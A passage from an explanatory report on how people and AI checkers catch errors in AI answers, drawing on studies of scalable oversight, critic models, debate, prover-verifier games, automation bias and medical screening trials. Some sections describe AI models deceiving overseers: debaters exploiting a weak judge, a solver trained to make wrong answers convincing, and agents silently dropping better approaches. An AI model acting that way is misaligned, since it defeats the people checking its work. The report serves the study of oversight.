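| The agent did nothing harmful along the way | Limit its access, and search the record of its commands | That no harmful command looked like a routine one |
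| A calculation is right | Compare it step by step with an independent one | That the two don't share a mistake |
| The conclusion follows from the evidence | Ask someone who has worked on the same question | That the agent didn't abandon a better approach too early |

The last row is the hardest to check, although the evidence often exists. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs of six days' work and found when the agents had abandoned their best ideas. A reviewer who has only the finished paper and an afternoon to read it depends on the agent to mention what it gave up.

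## Can AI systems help people check AI answers?

Another AI system may help a reviewer judge an answer they can't judge alone. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided.

To test such a method, researchers need questions that they can answer reliably but the participants can't. They often choose questions on which a model does better than the participants but worse than experts, a design called sandwiching. Participants give one verdict alone and a second with help, and the researchers compare both with the trusted answer. The second verdicts should be more accurate than the first, and they should also be more accurate than accepting everything the model says, because otherwise the checking adds nothing.

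In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A 2023 model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and they could question it freely. They scored 55% on their own and 71% with the model, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answers.

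The participants were right in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's original answer was wrong. Judging from their overall score, they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers (about 18%), so they added more errors than they corrected. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In most of the others, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several replies.

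An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. This strategy beats the model alone only while people can answer questions the model gets wrong.

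### Critiques

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists possible faults in the answer. The reviewer then only has to judge whether each fault is real, which is often easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find faults in summaries of long passages. They asked writers to put a hidden flaw into some summaries and record what it was. Other people then looked for faults, either without help or with up to eight critiques from the model. They found 27% of the planted flaws without critiques and 45% with them, in about the same time, so even with critiques they missed more than half. The writers considered 73% of the faults reported without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those reported with them, so the critiques did not noticeably lower people's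 standards.

The study also found signs that models could recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw. If that is still true, a critic's failure to point out a flaw is weak evidence that there is none.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to code by training a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether the critiques mentioned the bug. OpenAI used these ratings to train a reward model, and used that model to train CriticGPT. Planting the bugs made the critiques easier to rate, because the raters already knew of one bug that a good critique should mention.

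CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with bugs that ChatGPT itself had introduced, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs, and it invented more when it was set to catch more real ones. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT while reporting fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by filtering out false claims.

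McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison favours the critic, because the answers it flagged were probably worse already and a persuasive critique could have lowered some ratings unfairly. Still, the critic directed people to many errors that a second rating alone would probably have missed.

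Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and the code samples were short. A critic may also list serious faults among many minor ones, as the AI reviewers did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so the reader has to decide which faults matter.

### Debate

Nobody answers a critic's objections, so a reviewer may never learn why an apparent fault isn't one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Each debater can attack the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to examine everything. In the speed limit example, one debater might cite the fall in injuries, and the other would point to the row for roads where the limit hadn't changed. The judge could then check that row without reading the whole report.

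*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical result from the proposal. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take far too long. The judge needs so little time because a false case must contain at least one false claim, and a perfect opponent will always direct the judge to it.

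In practice, debaters can miss the flaw or judges can misunderstand it. Theorists are still working on rules that guarantee the right result when the judge has human limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents one set of rules and proves that improving on it would require further assumptions about how people judge.

Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. The researchers assign the adviser a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that making them more persuasive made judges more accurate. More persuasive single advisers made judges less accurate, because judges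 agreed with them more often whether they were right or wrong.

These tests were easier than many real disputes because debaters could quote the hidden story and judges could see that the quotations were genuine. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges that had the same information as the debaters did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without hiding a text from them. The questions covered ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read three rounds of debate between two copies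 of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The percentages correspond to 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. That gain is unlikely to be chance, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, and 53 out of 92 is still consistent with guessing. The two groups also differed by only nine points at the end, which could be chance with groups this small. The study is fair evidence that debate moves people away from mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't show that they can then judge reliably.

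People who were more confident in their verdicts were more often right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate participants with those who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, but combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy.

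People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). The study used claims about COVID-19 and recruited both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time with debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Replacing the human judge with a model is cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models were right far more often before the debate than people were after it, so someone who only wanted the answers would have done better by asking either model directly. But that requires a model that honestly reports what it knows, and researchers developed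 debate for cases where nobody can assume this.

The main objection to debate is that a debater defending a wrong answer can win by being persuasive. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, which may not be true for every judge or subject. Training can make the problem worse. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes.

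The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters also affects how well debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best at a given gap, but all four worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train the answering model to write solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without this goal, rewarding it only for getting school mathematics problems right. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Paid reviewers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate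 at judging them.

Next, the researchers trained a solver and a much smaller checker in alternating rounds:

1. The checker learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples with known answers.
2. The solver writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and that the checker rates as convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
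3. The solver's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the checker's next round of training, and the process repeats.

The sneaky role is meant to keep the solver from exploiting the checker's weaknesses, as models can exploit those of human raters. Successful tricks become training examples for the checker. Over the rounds, the solver needed more and more training to find a new trick.

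The method worked with smaller checkers, trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because such a small model can't follow the mathematics. A checker as large as the solver did not become harder to fool.

Human reviewers with 45 seconds also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained solver got many more problems right. Reviewers also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws. If the effect is real, the training also produces a model that is good at deceiving hurried readers, so someone has to make sure that only the helpful role reaches users.

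Training a model to write checkable solutions reduced its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the solver in the 2024 study reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the final answer. The translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

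On school mathematics, Kim and Lee's solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with its translator, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with roughly the 2024 method. That method may reduce accuracy less than the 22.3% suggests, because the single model could not reason before writing its checkable solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

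*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) supports the original diagnosis, since training for correctness alone produced the least readable reasoning, about two points below the untrained model's. An AI did the rating, so the only human evidence in these three studies comes from school mathematics, with a 45-second time limit. The 2024 method also needs problems with known answers, so it would work on open questions only if the training carried over to them.

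### Comparing samples and models

A user without a critic or debate can ask the model the same question several times. If the question has one right answer and the model gives several different ones, at most one can be right. Semantic entropy measures this variation by grouping the answers by meaning, and it is higher when they are spread over more groups. The measure can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

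A second model may not make the same error. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and then measured how improbable the answer was according to another model. If the second model assigns probability pₜ to each of the answer's T tokens, its "surprise" is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

If the checking model gives every token a probability of 50%, the surprise is 2, and at 1% it is 100. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. Pairs of equally large models from different families did at least as well on MMLU as pairs with a much stronger checker. The best pair in the main results, OLMo 7B with Qwen 7B as the checker, reached 0.90.

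Gorbett and Jana also compared several ways of using a second model, in pairs where it was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points. The figures are average AUROCs:

| Method | MMLU | Trivia, with documents | Trivia, without documents | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Measure the second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
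| Compare the answer with the second model's own | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ask the first model ten times | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking the second model for its opinion of the answer was hardly better than chance on three of the tests. Having it answer the question itself worked much better. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and stronger models are probably better at judging an answer directly. Even so, it makes sense to ask the second model the original question without showing it the first answer, which also avoids the sycophancy that a suggested answer can cause. Part of the advantage in the table comes from the second model's greater accuracy, and a user who knows which model is better could just use that one.

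Disagreement between two models doesn't help identify wrong answers when both have the same gaps in their knowledge. On trivia questions with documents provided, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B were almost equally accurate. Treating Mistral's answers as more likely to be wrong when Qwen assigned them a low probability gave an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance (0.5).

Leading models also make many of the same mistakes, or one can lead another to accept a mistake. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the verifier in an exchange about each answer. The procedure marked 52% of the answers as high-confidence. Of those, 59.0% were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. A reviewer who checked only the rest would see about 61% of the errors and miss the other 39%, which both models had approved.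 The procedure separated right answers from wrong ones best in mathematics, where 77% of the high-confidence answers were right, compared with 28% of the rest. In engineering, the high-confidence answers were right less often than the rest (31% against 56%), though there were only 25 questions.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. In between, the result depends on the correlation r between their misses. When each misses a share m, the share that both miss is

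m² + r × m(1 − m).

If each checker misses 20% of errors (m = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), both miss 12% of errors (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). In a batch of 1,000 answers with 50 errors, the pair lets through 2 errors if the misses are independent, 6 if the correlation is 0.5 and 10 if it is 1. A user who sees two approvals can't tell how correlated the misses are.

Adding a second checker can also increase false alarms, meaning rejections of right answers. If each checker rejects 10% of right answers, and one objection is enough to reject an answer, the pair rejects 19% of right answers when the checkers' false alarms are independent. So the independence that helps catch errors also produces more false alarms. Requiring both checkers to object cuts false alarms to 1% but raises the share of missed errors to 36%, if both kinds of mistake are independent.

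Adding more AI checkers of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues gave false beliefs to some of the judges in panels of AI judges. Expanding a panel of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from three to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy, whether the judges voted or discussed. During discussion, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, whether it was right or wrong. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from five different models, while in panels of seven copies of the same model accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the gain may not come entirely from the different models.

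An organisation can estimate how much two checkers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same planted errors and counting how many both miss. If each misses 20 out of 100 and they miss 15 of the same ones, their agreement on real work is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers would be.

### AI reviewers that miss errors and AI reviewers that reject too much

Many organisations have AI systems review work before a person does, or instead of one. These systems can miss real errors or describe things that aren't there. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to an AI conference, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two older open-weight models caught 12.1% of them. Adding one sentence that told the models to cross-check the paper raised this to 22.2%. When the models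 received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

The AI reviewers were also too generous. On the unaltered papers, human reviewers gave clear rejections an average score of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the models' average scores were all between 7.0 and 8.1. Alharbi did not measure how many of the planted errors human reviewers would have caught, and newer models may catch more than the ones tested.

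*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite failure. Five AI reviewers judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each wrong recommendation broke one requirement, and there was always a customer review available that showed this. The researchers varied how much the recommending model appeared to have checked, from no account of its steps to a detailed account in which it claimed to have verified every requirement.

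More detailed accounts did not make reviewers more trusting. Reviewers caught over 99% of the errors in every version, but the share of right recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60% as the accounts became more detailed. The statistical measure of how well they told right from wrong stayed about the same, although the test left little room for improvement because they already caught nearly every error.

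The models in this average differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed, while Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Its confidence did not help identify these errors, averaging 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Some of these rejections were reasonable, because the customer reviews in this part of the experiment had no labels. In about 60% of the false alarms, the AI reviewer said it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. When Chen and colleagues added the restaurants' names, that complaint disappeared and false alarms fell sharply. But in the three open-weight models, false alarms still rose as the account became more detailed, from 25% to 65% in Qwen3-Next. In many of the remaining rejections, the AI reviewer treated a requirement as unmet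 because no customer review confirmed it.

The amount of material can have a similar effect. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that when six AI reviewers, including leading models, had more to check at once, they rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect work and became no better at telling them apart.

A test that counts only caught errors would give a high score to an AI reviewer that also rejects many right answers. Suppose an AI reviewer catches every error but rejects 60% of right answers, and 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong. It rejects all 50 wrong answers and 570 right ones, so only 8% of its rejections are justified, and someone has to check 620 answers to find the 50 errors. After a few dozen false alarms, that person may start overruling the AI reviewer without checking the answers.

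## Which ways of organising review help people catch errors?

Organisations usually leave the final decision to a person, even when AI systems do some of the checking. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 to examine whether people and AI do better together than apart. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

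People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to people working with an AI, because the higher of two measured scores is often partly luck. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, show no overall effect.

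When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). For example, in judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. So for every 100 reviews, people wrongly overruled the AI four more times than they rightly overruled it. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

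Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, including language models, and reports the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the difference shrank to g = −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

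Adding a person to a strong AI therefore doesn't guarantee fewer errors. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

Cognitive forcing functions are steps, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, naming the right ingredient in nine of the 12 questions.

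Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The figures for right suggestions are estimates worked out from the other results.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
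| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers when the AI was right (estimated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people using them still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The designs may also have increased underreliance, since accuracy when the AI was right seems to have been about five points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

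If the estimate is correct, forcing gains 19 right answers per 100 wrong suggestions and loses 5 per 100 right ones. With a share x of the suggestions wrong, it improves accuracy when

0.19x > 0.05(1 − x),

or when x is above about 21%. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing people to reflect on every answer would lower accuracy, though it could still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer did more than about five times as much harm as missing a right one. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way with a more accurate model.

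The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than a delay. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they liked less and trusted less. When people had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, the benefit of forcing was clear only among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Their share of right answers when the suggestion was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while the share for everyone else rose from 3% to 6%.

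Answering before seeing the AI's response is harder when the answer is a piece of writing. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own response first. This didn't reduce the harm from hallucinations, and people relied on the AI more when the requirement was removed, possibly because they had found it too much effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also warns that too much disruption can reduce performance.

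A shorter commitment may avoid some of this. A lawyer could write down the two biggest risks in a contract before opening the AI's list, instead of drafting a full review. The 2024 study recommends forcing people to think only when the AI doesn't display high confidence. That would save effort, but it would skip the confident errors that reviewers most need help catching.

### Warnings about doubtful answers

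Warnings can direct a reviewer's attention to particular answers, but they help only if they appear mostly on wrong ones. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw the AI's explanation, along with its confidence whenever that confidence was low, did not do detectably better than people who saw only the explanation. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

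A randomised trial from June 2026 had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked on six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and the researchers had put serious errors into those for three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation they saw also had a rating, shown as a number and a coloured light.

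The ratings came from three AI models, which the trial's registered plan lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the model under review. The light was red if the three models' average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The plan allowed about 75 minutes for all six cases.

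Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in graded the diagnostic reasoning, much as in the earlier trial with planted errors. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the warnings helped, but the true gain could be anywhere from very small to quite large.

The trial combined the two warnings, so their effects can't be separated. Its main result is also a single score for all six cases, which doesn't distinguish overreliance from underreliance. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. But the lights could also have made physicians more willing to accept correct recommendations, or less willing to accept some of them.

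The coloured light gave physicians a second opinion on each case as well as a reminder to think, so how much it helps depends on how well the three models detect errors. The researchers had planted these errors, and models may detect planted errors more easily than ones they would have made themselves. In a hospital, a wrong diagnosis that all three models accepted would get a green light, and the physician might then be less likely to question it.

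### Training and experience

Teaching people about AI errors may help, but it isn't enough. All the physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and they still did much worse with flawed advice. The trial doesn't show how they would have done without the course. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common biases beforehand.

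Professional experience also gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

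| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others, but when a suggestion was wrong, they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Radiologists at every level of experience departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from following bad advice, because radiologists given a wrong suggestion also lost the help of a right one.

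### A second reader, and how to use one

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. A second reader can find a cancer that the first overlooked, but can also raise false alarms. In the Swedish programme, radiologists can take a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The second reader can be an AI. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports on a Swedish study by Karin Dembrower and colleagues in which one radiologist and an AI did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms overall. But people may look less carefully when they expect another reader to catch what they miss. In one experiment, doctors found less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

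*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger Swedish trial that used AI to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. A computer randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, an image-recognition system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

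Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The score was partly meant to counter the difficulty of finding rare targets, since knowing that a scan is high-risk gives radiologists a reason to search harder. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. It hid these marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading, so they looked for themselves before seeing what the AI had marked.

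In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. The table combines both reports.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
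| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI found a larger share of the cancers, raised almost the same number of false alarms and did 44% fewer readings. They kept false alarms low partly by overruling the AI. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the AI was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 38.9% of this group. Recalling the whole group would have added about 400 recalls.

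The improvement in detection may overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer were found between screenings (roughly 82 compared with 93), and that difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might not have appeared for more than two years, and a few might never have caused harm. However, most were small invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and finding such cancers early is useful. The trial also can't separate the effects of the sorting, the visible scores and the marks, and the radiologists knew which group they were reading.

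A company could sort language models' answers in a similar way and send the riskiest ones to two reviewers. It would need a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the models' stated confidence often doesn't. In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its wrong answers a confidence of 90 or above, so sorting by confidence would have sent most of its errors to a single reviewer.

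### Rotation and planted errors

Organisations can also change who reviews and test whether reviewers are paying attention. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week and sometimes bringing in outside experts. The reasoning is that people unfamiliar with a system trust it less readily, but the article doesn't measure how these changes affect how often reviewers accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Newcomers may catch more errors, but they may also reject more right answers because they don't know the work's conventions. Rotation is therefore probably safest among people who all know the subject.

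Coney also suggests planting errors in AI outputs and telling the whole team, without naming anyone, how many the reviewers caught. The organisation can then use this catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted errors and find k real ones, the number of real errors they missed is about

k(1 − c)/c.

For example, reviewers who catch 60% of the planted errors and find 30 real ones have probably missed about 20 more real ones. This estimate is only reliable if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If someone plants obvious spelling mistakes while the model's real errors are invented clauses in contracts, the estimate of missed errors will be far too low.

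To measure underreliance, an organisation that plants errors also needs to include answers that someone has independently confirmed as right, and count how many the reviewers reject. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out.

Planting errors might improve attention as well as measure it, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more correct answers. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an answer, and comparing their confidence with their results. Reviewers who are very sure but miss many planted errors probably need to look at the evidence more often.

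### Keeping the skill to review

All these arrangements need reviewers who can recognise an error without the AI's help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors got worse at working unaided after they began using AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the day.

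The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

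The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The largest drops were at the centres with the highest initial detection rates, which might have fallen anyway if they were partly due to luck.

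The examinations with AI also raise doubts about whether AI caused doctors to lose skill. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced. If only unaided performance had suffered, the rate with AI should probably have been higher than before. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. An editorial in response to another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy a "reassuring signal". The Polish result is therefore a reason to monitor doctors' performance, but weak evidence of deskilling from AI.

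If the drop was real, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, regular practice without AI may not be enough, since these doctors still did nearly half their examinations that way, and the remedy would also have to address attention.

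A hospital could have doctors record their own findings before the AI's marks appear, as the Swedish radiologists did, and regularly show them how well they perform without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also propose studying cognitive forcing and running trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI. Tracking individual doctors would take longer than the Polish study's three months, which gave too few examinations per doctor to judge any of them reliably.

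## How much checking is worth its cost?

Reviewing answers takes time that people could spend on other work, so a check should save more on average than it costs. It saves something only when the answer is wrong and the reviewer notices. With error rate e, catch rate c, avoidable loss L (what catching the error saves) and a check that costs K, the check is worth making when

e × c × L > K.

Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors and each review costs $30. Then 1.2% of reviews catch an error, so the organisation spends $30/0.012 = $2,500 for each error it catches. The reviews are worth their cost if catching an error saves more than that. If an error would do $3,000 of damage but costs $600 to correct when caught, catching it saves $2,400, which is $100 less than the organisation spends to catch it.

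False alarms add to the cost of checking. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of correct answers and each of those rejections wastes $100 of work, the break-even loss rises to about $2,660.

### Permanent harm and repeated use

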